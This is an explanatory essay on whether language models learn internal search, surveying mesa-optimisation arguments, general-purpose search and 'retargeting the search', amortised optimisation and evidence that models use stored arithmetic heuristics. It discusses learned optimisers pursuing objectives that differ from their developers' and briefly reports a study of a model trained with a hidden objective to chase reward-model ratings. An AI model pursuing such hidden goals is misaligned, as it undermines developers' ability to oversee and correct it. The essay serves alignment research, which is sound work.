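# Do trained language models run a search algorithm, and how would overfitting show it?

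## What it would mean for a language model to search

A search algorithm is a procedure that considers several candidates, scores them and returns one based on its score. Navigation software compares routes this way, and chess engines compare moves. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, without writing a search algorithm into it. Researchers disagree about whether training produces one anyway. Some argue that a network trained to solve varied problems will learn to run a search internally. Others argue that language models apply a very large number of heuristics, which are learned rules that map a situation to an answer without comparing alternatives. A third group doubts that any simple algorithm describes what these models do.

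Whether a model searches affects how it may fail. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argued that a model that searches has its own objective, which may differ from the one its developers used in training. Such a model may also choose a candidate because of an error in the candidate's score, which is a weakness of searches in general.

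### How a language model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token of the input into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the design that most current models share, the transformer. Each of its layers has two blocks. An attention block lets each position in the text draw in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total that researchers call the residual stream. If x(l) is the residual stream on entry to layer l, then, leaving out some normalisation steps,

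x(l+1) = x(l) + attention(x(l)) + feedforward(x(l) + attention(x(l))).

The numbers that the layers compute are the model's activations. They change with the input, while the weights are set during training and stay fixed during use. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. After each pass, a program around the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

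The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can perform in one forward pass. An 80-layer model performs 80 layer updates per token, however hard the question is. A layer also cannot reuse its own output within a pass, so a procedure that repeats one operation ten times in sequence needs ten learned copies of that operation at different depths. A chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, loosens this limit because each token becomes input to the next pass and can carry a result from the last layer back to the first.

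### The parts of a search

A search, such as finding a route on a small map, has a space of candidates, a generator that produces candidates from that space, an evaluator that scores them, and a selection rule that chooses among them based on the scores.

Suppose a driver wants the shortest way from Start to Goal along one-way roads. From Start, roads lead to A (2 km), B (4 km) and C (5 km). A has one road onward, to D (7 km). B has a road to D (2 km) and another to Goal (7 km). C has a road to E (6 km) and another to Goal (9 km). From D to Goal is 4 km, and from E to Goal is 5 km. The space holds five complete routes:

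| Route | Length |
|---|---|
| Start, A, D, Goal | 13 km |
| Start, B, D, Goal | 10 km |
| Start, B, Goal | 11 km |
| Start, C, Goal | 14 km |
| Start, C, E, Goal | 16 km |

The generator produces routes from the roads on the map, the evaluator adds up the road lengths in each route, and the selection rule picks the route with the smallest total. A candidate's score is the evaluator's output, and its true value is how good it really is. The two can differ if the map contains a mistake.

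Brute force scores every complete route and keeps the best. Search effort N, the number of candidates considered, is then 5. The method is reliable but scales badly, because ten choices at each of ten junctions make ten billion routes.

A tree search builds routes one road at a time, so it measures a beginning shared by several routes only once. It can also abandon a route before completing it. Once it has found the 10 km route, it can drop Start, C, E, which is already 11 km long, without checking the last road.

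A* (pronounced "A-star") also estimates the distance remaining, and always extends the partial route for which the distance covered plus this estimate is smallest. Suppose the estimates are straight-line distances to Goal, which are 9 km from A, 5 from B, 8 from C and 3 from D. After the first step the totals are 2 + 9 = 11 for A, 4 + 5 = 9 for B and 5 + 8 = 13 for C. A* therefore extends B, which gives D a total of 6 + 3 = 9 and the direct road to Goal a total of 11. It extends D next and reaches Goal at 10 km. This is the shortest route, and A* can stop without extending A or C, because a straight line is never longer than the road, so any route through A is at least 11 km and any route through C at least 13 km.

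*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list of parts for algorithms that plan sequences of actions: a representation of states, a transition model (which states an action can lead to), a heuristic function for deciding what to explore next, and a value function for choosing the final plan. Separating the last two is useful because an algorithm can use different criteria for exploring and for choosing. A* explores paths by their estimated total length but chooses by the actual length of the finished path. The chess engine Stockfish uses rules for ordering and pruning moves to guide its exploration, and a learned evaluation function to judge the positions it reaches. The "heuristic function" in this list is a component of a search, whereas in the debate over language models "heuristics" usually means stored rules used instead of search.

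A driver who had memorised "go to B, then D" would also arrive after 10 km, so the driver's behaviour on this map doesn't show whether they searched. If the road from B to D closes, a driver who searches again will find the 11 km route through B, while one who only memorised the original route will have no alternative.

### Four places where search may occur

Training is itself a search over weights. The learning algorithm tries a setting of the weights, measures the error on training examples and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers for this reason, although some researchers hesitate to call the gradual adjustment of one candidate a search. A well-known failure of training is overfitting, in which a model fits the accidents of its training examples as well as the pattern behind them, and so does worse on new examples than on those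 it trained on. For instance, a curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements and still miss an eleventh by a wide margin.

The search could also happen within a single forward pass. The candidates would then be patterns of activation, and some layers would have to represent them while others scored them and suppressed the lower-scoring ones. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model could not enumerate a long list of candidates, so its procedure would more likely be short or approximate.

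A model has more room to search in its chain of thought. It can write down several options, comment on each and choose one, and the length of the text limits how much it can search.

Finally, an outside program may search over the model's outputs. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), one of several recent surveys of such programs, treats search-based planning as partly a job for the software around the model, which has to keep the candidates, test them and choose which branch should get more computation. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In repeated sampling, the program draws complete answers independently and then selects among them. In what the survey calls search proper, the program also evaluates partial answers and uses the results to decide where to continue. Both fit the broader definition used here because they select the candidate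 they return by its score.

In chess, a search program can use a neural network that may or may not search internally. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines a network from the Leela Chess Zero project both by itself and inside Leela's search engine, with budgets from 1 to 2,048 nodes (roughly, positions examined). The engine's search is explicit in its source code, but that code does not reveal whether the network also looks ahead within one forward pass.

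Developers write a language model's training procedure and the outside program, so there is little dispute about whether either one searches. The dispute is about the forward pass and the chain of thought, where the model would have had to learn any search it does.

### Structural and behavioural definitions

To look for search in a forward pass, researchers need a definition they can apply to a large number of unlabelled arithmetic operations. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective, and that explicitly represents that objective. They call a trained model that fits this description a mesa-optimiser. Because the definition is about internal structure, inputs and outputs alone cannot show whether a system meets it. A bottle cap, for example, dependably keeps water in a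 bottle, but it runs no algorithm, and the person who designed it did the searching.

A behavioural definition classifies a system by what it brings about. One much-discussed version counts a system as optimising if it tends towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and continues to do so after a disturbance. A program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess meets this test, because it still converges on 1.414 if someone overwrites the guess halfway through. But a metal bar with one hot end arguably meets it too, since its temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern. A program that finds the square root by algebra in one step may fail the test, because it has no sequence of guesses to disturb. *Defining optimization*, a short account of the problem from agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), reports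 that the field has no accepted formal definition, although people tend to feel they recognise an optimising system when they see one.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* draws a different distinction. A selection process can try out explicit options and get feedback on each before committing to one. A control process, such as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile, follows one path and cannot compare it with others. A chess program is both, because it has to play a real game well, move by move, and does so by examining many moves internally. Demski describes the two as clusters without a sharp border. As evaluating each option takes more resources, a selection process can check fewer of them, until it has to produce one good option on the first try and has become a controller. He also objects to reserving the word "optimisation" for selection, because a controller may pursue a target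 powerfully without any internal search. Under this distinction, a model that produced good answers without comparing alternatives would be a controller, however capable it was.

The structural definition looks firmer, but it could count even ordinary image classifiers as searching. A classifier starts from an enormous range of possible pictures, discards noise and irrelevant detail layer by layer, and ends with one label. If choosing one option out of 2^k counts as k bits of optimisation, a classifier with 1,024 labels performs ten bits of optimisation on every image. Alignment researchers looking for search in transformers have raised this case because few people would call it search. Hubinger and colleagues likewise hold that image classifiers do not, in general, perform optimisation themselves.

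At its last step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding program may pick the highest-scoring one. In a literal sense, this is a search over tokens, but the model itself outputs only the full set of probabilities, and it may compute them without weighing any alternatives. One reasonable criterion for search is that each score comes from examining the candidate. Navigation software meets this criterion because it represents a route and calculates its length, whereas an image classifier may produce all its label scores in a single calculation on the image, without testing any label individually.

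The opposite risk is missing a search because it looks unfamiliar. People seldom search by listing complete solutions. A chess player may first look for threats that any good plan has to answer, and someone planning a long journey may first establish that it requires a flight. The candidates in such a search are constraints or subgoals, which a network might encode in a compressed form that no experimenter anticipated. One proposal responded by widening the definition of search to cover random generation with pruning, gradient descent and binary search. It defined search roughly as a process that starts with some options, repeatedly uses them to produce new sets of options, and ends with one action. The proposal conceded that this was too broad to help anyone identify search in a network, and suggested looking for smaller steps instead, such as generating, evaluating or eliminating options.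 However, finding one such step would not establish that the others are present.

### Tools for looking inside a network

A structural claim calls for evidence from the activations, and five techniques supply most of it.

- A probe is a small model, often linear, that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations.
- Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input, and measures how the output changes.
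- Ablation sets an activation to zero or to its average value, and measures what the network can no longer do.
- The logit lens applies the model's final conversion into token scores to an intermediate layer, as if the computation had stopped there.
- Steering pushes activations along a chosen direction to change the model's behaviour, an approach that *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) connects with the large body of evidence that models represent many features as directions.

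These methods provide evidence of different strengths. Zhang and colleagues rate probing as weak evidence of cause because a probe may recover information that the network never uses; *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the same warning. The logit lens depends on intermediate layers encoding tokens as the final layer does, which is only approximately true. Patching and ablation give stronger evidence, but they take more resources and the intervention itself may create artefacts. In one patching experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers added noise to the words "Space Needle" until the model no longer favoured the answer "Seattle". They then restored individual activations from a clean run. The activations that brought the answer back showed where the model carried the fact.

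A probe that reads a later chess move from a network's activations would show that the activations contain information about that move, but not that the network had compared it with another. Better evidence of search would come from altering the activations that seem to hold a candidate move's score and finding that the network's choice changes accordingly. A failed probe would not rule out search, since the network may represent its candidates in a form the probe cannot read.

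## The view that training produces models that search

Researchers who expect trained models to search argue mainly from how training works. Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known version in 2019. They were mostly thinking of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and of systems more advanced than any at the time. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) applies the same reasoning to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. That includes models trained to predict the next word.

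### The argument from compression

Hubinger and colleagues argue that, all else being equal, training on a hard enough task will tend to produce a model that searches. Their first premise is that some tasks, such as chess, require a complex policy, or rule for what to do in each situation. Tic-tac-toe does not, because a few simple rules give perfect play. The second premise is that training tends to favour simpler models over more complex ones that perform equally well. The third is that a search procedure is a compact way to encode a complex policy, because the model only has to store a method for finding good actions, not the actions themselves.

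They use mazes as an illustration, and counting the possible mazes shows how large the saving can be. A square maze with 5 cells on each side has 40 places where a wall could separate two neighbouring cells. Each place either has a wall or doesn't, so there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible mazes, and a table of solutions needs an entry for each. A maze with 10 cells on each side has 180 such places, so the table needs about 1.5 × 10^54 entries.

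The same path-finding program can work for both sizes. It keeps a list of cells, starting with the entrance. For each cell in order, it adds any reachable neighbours not yet listed and records which cell led to them. When it reaches the exit, it follows these records back to the entrance. The program takes about twenty lines in an ordinary programming language, or fewer than 10,000 bits.

A search program can be shorter than a stored route even for a single maze. Each step is one of four directions and takes two bits to record, so a route of 6,000 steps takes 12,000 bits, which is more than the search program takes. If training favoured short descriptions strongly enough, it could produce a solver for all mazes from a training set of only one maze.

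However, a lookup table is the weakest alternative to compare with search. Someone who walks through a maze with one hand on the left wall will get from the entrance to the exit, as long as both are in the outer wall. This rule is shorter than the path-finding program and compares no routes. It may miss the shortest route in a maze with loops and may never reach a goal in the middle, but it shows that compression favours general rules over memorised answers, and favours search only where no shorter rule performs as well. *Institutional AI* (2026), which relies on the compression argument, also compares search with lookup tables and with encoding a policy directly. Neither comparison shows whether a set of heuristics shared across many situations would be shorter than a search.

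### The argument from varied tasks

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search becomes more useful as tasks become more varied. They measure optimisation in bits, one for each halving of the options, and hypothesise that a given level of performance takes a minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits by tuning the model in advance, or the model can supply them by searching when it meets a problem.

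Suppose there are M kinds of problem, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training can supply P bits in total. Building a search that contributes x bits to every problem costs f(x) of them. Training spreads the rest evenly over the M kinds of problem, so each one receives

(P − f(x))/M + x bits.

For example, let P be 1,000, and let a search that contributes 20 bits cost 500 bits to build:

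| Kinds of problem (M) | Bits per problem without search | Bits per problem with search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 120 |
| 25 | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20.5 |

Search is worth building once M is greater than f(x)/x, which is 25 here. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. For language, the most doubtful assumption is that different problems have nothing in common. Texts share grammar, facts and stock phrases, so tuning a model on one text helps it with others. M should therefore be far smaller than the number of texts.

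People often plan what they write, so a model that predicts human text may benefit from a process similar to planning. A chain of thought could also make search more likely, because it lets the model store intermediate results. A penalty on running time could make search less likely. In 2019 developers typically used far more computation to train a model than to run it, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this generally favoured networks of highly tuned heuristics.

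Gradient descent must also be able to reach a search algorithm through small improvements. This could be difficult if a search gives no benefit until most of its parts are in place. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) offers some evidence that training can sometimes overcome this difficulty. It describes a transformer that performs depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails and then backs up to try another. With k layers, the transformer can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, or 5 for five layers and 129 for ten. The paper proves that gradient-based training can find this solution from suitably curated chains of thought, but the proof does not cover training on ordinary text.

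### General-purpose search

Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Unlike a maze solver, people can plan for many kinds of goals. His example is a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. He thinks many people who doubt that models search are imagining a process that proposes complete plans and discards the bad ones, which would be very inefficient.

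His alternative uses constraints, subproblems and abstraction. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries will probably look for a free time first, because time is the tightest constraint and there are plenty of shops. Finding a free time is a subproblem they can solve separately. They then choose a shop near wherever they will be, and if they want frozen food, they prefer a time just before going home. The plan is abstract at this stage because it specifies a time and a place but leaves out details such as the space in the car. With 40 possible times, 12 shops and 10 routes, there are 4,800 complete plans to compare. Choosing a time, then a shop and then a route takes at most 62 checks, but this only works well if the early choices seldom rule out every good later one.

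An efficient search also needs heuristics to decide where to look, and these are often specialised. Wentworth gives two reasons why a general search could still use them. First, it can get heuristics by relaxing a problem, which means ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem that remains and using that solution as a guide. If a planner ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, and its length is the kind of estimate that A* uses. Second, he argues that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with road trips between most pairs of towns, and a busy person can start by finding a time when they are free, whether they are planning a meeting or a trip to the cinema.

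One commenter objected that Wentworth's definition is too broad because it seems to include fitting a line to data with a fixed matrix calculation, which compares no options. Another asked whether a computer that lists the open shops still has to go through all of them. The response was that enumeration is fine for a small subproblem, and that most of the work is reducing a large problem to small ones. Such a process would still count as search under the narrower definition if it compared options at some stage.

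Wentworth expects training to produce such a process for reasons close to the compression argument. The fewer parameters a policy depends on, the more settings of the network's weights implement it, because the other parameters can vary freely. Training is therefore more likely to find one of those settings. If each parameter could take 16 values, a policy that left 100 more parameters free than another would have 16^100 times as many settings. Training on varied problems also rewards generality, and a few general components need fewer parameters than many specialised ones. A reply added that developers now rarely repeat training examples, which makes memorised answers less useful.

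He also points out that a search procedure can call itself. For example, a procedure that accepts any start and end point can plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by planning the legs to and from Sacramento, so the model needs only one copy of it. According to another reply, this advantage depends on recurrence, the ability to run the same component repeatedly, which transformers lack within a forward pass. A chain of thought lets a model reuse its layers, so this part of the argument is stronger for models that write out their reasoning.

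### Retargeting the search

If a model contained a general-purpose search, developers might be able to choose what it searched for. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, which Wentworth posted a few days earlier, proposes to "just retarget the search". Developers would find the model's internal representation of a suitable target, such as what the user intends. They would then locate the search process and rewire it to use this representation as its goal.

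The proposal assumes that the model has such a representation and a search that can accept different goals. If both assumptions held, the proposal would solve the inner alignment problem, which is the problem of making a model's own objective match the one its developers specified. Developers would still have to specify the right objective, which is the outer alignment problem. Wentworth himself doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligent system, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

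In the discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a critic objected that a model might consider only ten plans. Most of its ability would then lie in generating those ten, and changing how it chose among them might achieve little. Retargeting a search is also more complicated when the search sets its own subgoals. Wentworth explained that developers should change only the outermost goal and let the search set its own subgoals. The critic then agreed that a trained model could have this structure and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it should fail, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role.

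Another critic used the chess engine Stockfish as a counterexample, because its heuristics are specialised for winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its rules for judging whether a move is likely to win and its table of solved endgames would no longer help. Retargeting therefore works best if a model's heuristics are as independent of its goal as Wentworth expects. *The pointer resolution problem* questions the other assumption and argues that a model's concepts for what people care about could be very fuzzy even if they exist.

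### The weaker claim about learning in context

Some people use "mesa-optimiser" in a much weaker sense. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues studied a language model they had trained to seek high ratings from a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. When a reader asked whether this made it a mesa-optimiser, another replied that every language model since GPT-3 (2020) has been one, because they all learn in context. For example, if a prompt pairs "sea" with "mer" and "dog" with "chien", then gives "house", a capable model will usually continue with "maison". It has narrowed down the possible tasks without any change to its weights.

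This is a much weaker claim than the 2019 definition requires. The model might score several possible tasks against the examples, or it might have learned a rule that maps such prompts directly to French translations. Learning in context doesn't show that a model explicitly represents an objective, has a general-purpose search or pursues any goal beyond the prompt. A third participant in the discussion accepted the term only in "a weak sense" and treated it as a matter of degree. On this view, the model with the hidden objective was optimising perhaps more than a model that writes random sports news, and roughly as much as one that follows detailed instructions.

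Estimates are much lower under the stricter definition. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger guessed that most systems of the time did not have the internal structure of a mesa-optimiser, but he stressed that he did not know. He thought even OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, probably relied mostly on heuristics. So someone could accept that all recent language models are mesa-optimisers in the weak sense and still doubt that any of them has an objective of its own.

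### Does training favour short programs?

The main empirical premise of the compression argument is that training favours simple models. Few people would dispute that chess needs a complex policy, and anyone can check that a path-finding program is short. But search is simple by some measures of simplicity and not by others.

One measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that produces a given output x. *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) explains that a program generated at random produces x with a probability of roughly 2^(−K(x)). An output whose shortest program is ten bits shorter is therefore about a thousand times more likely. Search does well by this measure because a short search program can produce very complex behaviour.

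The case for search is weaker if simplicity includes running time. On the AXRP podcast, Hubinger compared a large, fast lookup table with a compact, slow search, and agreed that selecting for shallow networks would work against search. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest or shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimiser.

Gradient descent may favour another kind of simplicity. One critic of Wentworth argued that training with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights, selects for a small L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A small norm doesn't imply a short description. A million different weights of around 0.001 have an L2 norm of about 1 but take a long list to write down, while a single weight of 10 has a larger norm and a very short description.

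The critic also proposed a test. If trained models left many parameters free, developers should be able to reproduce GPT-3's abilities in a network 10 to 100 times smaller. But the critic wrote in 2022 that performance dropped sharply when networks were shrunk by about half. Models far smaller than GPT-3 have since outperformed it, but differences in training data make the comparison hard to interpret. Another participant questioned the test because the free directions in weight space may be combinations of many parameters, which developers cannot simply delete. This participant also argued that networks with fewer independent features occupy broader regions of weight space, so a small norm and a short description might be related.

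Theorists are still working out how these measures fit together. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) distinguishes description length from the learning coefficient, which acts as a count of the parameters that effectively matter. Description length is central to Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that considers all programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers regularly use Solomonoff induction in explanations of deep learning. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so real training can at best approximate it. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, connects the two kinds of measure by bounding the prediction errors of an idealised learner that uses neural networks. An earlier sketch, *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, likens such learning to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, running time and memory.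 Those limits would rule out a search that took too long, however short its program was.

None of this establishes that gradient descent favours search. When the host of AXRP asked whether search is simple as measured by the L2 norm or network size, Hubinger said he did not know and had no strong results.

A more direct test would be to train networks on a task they could solve either by search or by heuristics, then examine their activations to see which they had learned. If the compression argument is right, search should become more common as the problems become more varied, provided the networks have enough layers to run it. If networks kept learning heuristics even where search had the shorter description, and gradient descent could reach both solutions, the premise would be false in the sense the argument needs. Evidence that networks become simpler during training would not be enough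 to confirm the premise in that sense, because a simple network may just be applying a simple rule. *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* claims such evidence for networks whose weights take only two values.

### Would Bayesian inference favour search?

One respondent to Wentworth set neural networks aside and asked whether Bayesian inference would favour general-purpose search at all. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis an initial weight, called its prior, and multiplies it by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the observed data. After rescaling, the new weights form the posterior. The respondent asked whether any general principle makes search algorithms dominate the posterior when the data consist of sequences of various lengths, as they do for models that learn in context.

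Whether training produces a model that searches seems to depend on both the data and the prior. If a search and a set of heuristics predict every sequence equally well, the data never change their relative weights, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. A prior that halves for every extra bit of program length gives the shorter program more weight. If the search predicts slightly better, its advantage grows with the amount of data. A gain of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 10,000 bits over a million tokens, which would offset the prior's penalty on a program 10,000 bits longer. If the heuristics predict better, their advantage grows in the same way.

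Search should have a clear advantage on a dataset of chess problems followed by their best moves. With ordinary text, the learner has to predict what people write, including their mistakes, so finding the best plan helps only to the extent that the writers found it too.

*Programs as Singularities* (2025) suggests that the posterior may also depend on how a program works. In models such as neural networks, many settings of the weights can make the same predictions, and more of them may lie close to one algorithm than to another. Two programs with identical predictions could then have different posterior probabilities, although this doesn't imply that the more probable one runs a search.

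## The view that models apply stored heuristics

The main argument against learned search is that comparing candidates takes computation that a trained network can use better in other ways. On this view, the optimising happens during training, which leaves the network with a large store of heuristics.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge describes the distinction behind this view in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Given a problem x, a direct optimiser searches for the answer y that maximises score(x, y). An amortised optimiser does most of its computation in advance. It starts from a collection of problems with good answers, and adjusts the parameters of a function f until f(x) is as close as possible to those answers across the collection. To solve a new problem, it only has to compute f(x). "Amortised" refers to spreading the one-off computation over many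 uses.

A chess program can be a direct or an amortised optimiser. If each position offers about 30 legal moves, a direct optimiser that looks four moves ahead, two for each side, has to evaluate about 30^4 = 810,000 positions before it makes one move. It needs little more than the rules, and it plays better if it has more time. An amortised optimiser is a network trained on positions paired with good moves, and it produces a move in one forward pass.

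How much computation the network saves depends on how many moves it plays. Using the search above to find good moves for a million training positions would take 810 billion evaluations. Each move the network later plays saves nearly 810,000 evaluations, so the total saved matches the number used to collect the data after about a million moves, not counting the computation needed to train the network. The drawback is that the network's play in unfamiliar positions depends entirely on how well its training generalizes to them.

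Many systems combine search with stored heuristics. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, uses a network to suggest promising moves and estimate the value of positions, so its tree search has to examine far fewer positions. Millidge thinks people also combine them, mostly acting on habit in familiar situations and planning when a task is new and they have the energy.

In this scheme, language models are amortised optimisers, and their training text is the collection of answers. Hubinger and colleagues' question about mesa-optimisers then becomes whether training an amortised optimiser can produce a direct optimiser inside it. Millidge accepts that it might, because solving some problems may be the best way to output the right answers. He is uncertain, but he expects powerful search to be difficult within a forward pass, which cannot loop or easily branch as a tree search does.

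One commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs. The belief that it must loop and branch comes from familiar tree-search programs, and networks without loops can compute a very wide range of functions. The transformer in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, whose look-ahead roughly doubles with each added layer, supports this reply. The commenter also argued that language models must do something close to search because they imitate goal-directed people so well. This argument is weaker because, as another participant pointed out, large-scale training could create heuristics that produce goal-directed behaviour without search.

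### The cost of comparing candidates

*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, an essay from August 2022, argues against the compression argument on the grounds that search takes too much computation. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is worth more than the computer's. If running time doesn't matter, the shortest program for a task is often a search. Bogosort is an extreme example, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. The program is tiny, but sorting ten different items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

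With gradient descent, by contrast, developers choose the network's size before training, which also fixes how much computation each forward pass performs. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise error within that limit, with no reward for using less computation. According to the essay, training probably does not favour short programs strongly enough to make up for the computation that search requires.

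As an illustration, the essay imagines a network limited to 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. That comes to 5 billion multiply-adds per pass. If the network compares k candidates at once, each gets at most 1/k of the budget, even if generating the candidates and choosing between them cost nothing:

| Candidates (k) | Multiply-adds per candidate | Memory per candidate |
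|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 billion | 100 kilobytes |
| 10 | 500 million | 10 kilobytes |
| 1,000 | 5 million | 100 bytes |
| 27,000 | about 185,000 | under 4 bytes |

The last row corresponds to looking three moves ahead in chess with 30 possible moves in each position. The network could instead evaluate candidates one after another and reuse the memory, but it would run out of steps. Ten candidates would get five steps each, and it could not evaluate more than 50 candidates.

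With this much computation, comparing ten candidates is worthwhile only if a small evaluator choosing among them gives better answers than a heuristic with ten times the computation. A transformer may be able to compare somewhat more candidates than the table suggests, because it applies the same layers at every position and could handle different candidates at different positions. A long list of candidates is therefore implausible, though a short one remains plausible.

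The essay allows for exceptions, such as randomised mazes. These may have no regularities for a heuristic to exploit, so search would need little extra computation by comparison, and a preference for simplicity could then favour search. The argument also leaves open whether models have goals, since training might still produce a controller, far more elaborate than a thermostat, that pursues a target without comparing options. The essay's author suggested the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which plays extremely well, probably without evaluating many possibilities before each action.

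Humans are a possible counterexample to this view, since evolution produced a species that plans. But the genome is small compared with the brain it helps to build, so evolution was under pressure to find compact descriptions. Large neural networks have far more parameters than they need and don't face that pressure. When a commenter objected that search seems central to human ability, the author replied that language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge over generations, explain human success better. This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because people could depend on culture and still search when they face a new problem.

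### Which plans the model considers

Rohin Shah accepts that a model might compare a few plans, but thinks the comparison would account for little of its ability. He raised the ten-plan objection to Wentworth's retargeting proposal. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes him as head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind.

Shah expects training to select strongly for computational efficiency. A model with 10^15 operations available cannot examine 10^100 possible plans. It could plausibly compare ten plans, or even a million, but some other process would first have to pick those out from the rest, nearly all of which are useless, and most of the model's ability would lie in that process.

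Suppose a model generates several plans and picks the best, the quality of its plans follows a normal distribution, and its evaluator makes no mistakes. The best of 10 plans is then on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of a million about 4.9. One respondent to Shah made a similar point in favour of search, that a modest amount of selection helps whenever the evaluator does better than chance. But going from 100 plans to a million takes 10,000 times as much computation and adds only about as much improvement as the first 100 did. If training can improve the typical plan by the same amount, the model gets that benefit without any extra computation per answer.

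Wentworth objected that Shah seemed to be equating search with brute force, although A* is a search that relies on heuristics. On the road map used earlier, A* extended only B and D after leaving Start. If all its estimates had been zero, it would have extended A, B, C and D before choosing the same route. With better estimates, A* considers fewer candidates but still compares them.

Shah answered that he had meant to include A*. He thinks A*'s estimates are so specific to one setting and one goal that a trained model would have little that could be called general-purpose search. Wentworth replied that a model could generate estimates for new problems by ignoring some of their constraints. So they disagree mainly about how general the heuristics are and how much of the problem-solving they do. Shah also starts with a low probability that models use retargetable search, because that is a very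 specific claim about how intelligence works and he finds the arguments for it fairly weak.

Even if Shah is right, a model could still make the errors that a search can make. A model that compares only ten plans can choose one because its evaluator overrated that plan, but it has fewer chances to make this mistake than a model that compares a million.

### A bag of heuristics

A model that doesn't search could instead get its ability from stored heuristics. In a post that Sodium (2024) quotes, Shah described systems trained by reinforcement learning as a "grab bag of heuristics" that tend to obtain high reward. He expected the heuristics of more powerful systems to become more general, but not to separate neatly into an objective, a model of the world and a search. Sodium's *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* develops a similar idea into a hypothesis about neural networks in general.

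Sodium, who writes under a pseudonym, uses "heuristic" for a simple, local function that a network learns from its training data. One heuristic might strengthen a "dog" signal when it detects both a dog's ears and snout. Another might add the information that Michael Jordan is a basketball player when his name appears. Each layer holds many heuristics, and later layers build on their outputs. A network can therefore handle new situations by combining heuristics in ways that never occurred in training. Sodium suggests, with less confidence, that learning and combining more heuristics may be enough to reach human-level AI and beyond.

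The most detailed evidence comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =" in a single forward pass. Using activation patching, they traced the answer to a small share of the neurons (individual units) in the feed-forward blocks. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the number tokens in that range.

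No single neuron of this kind can identify the answer, but several together can. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, which leaves 31 numbers. Another responds to the operands' last digits, 6 and 8, and favours results that end in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. A third that favours results below 165 would then make 158 the most favoured result.

The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to a heuristic they had defined. When they disabled all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the prompts that heuristic applied to fell by 29% on average, from a starting level of 95%. The model still got many answers right, partly because other heuristics supported the same result. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public snapshots from its training, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every training stage they tested. They found no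 sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

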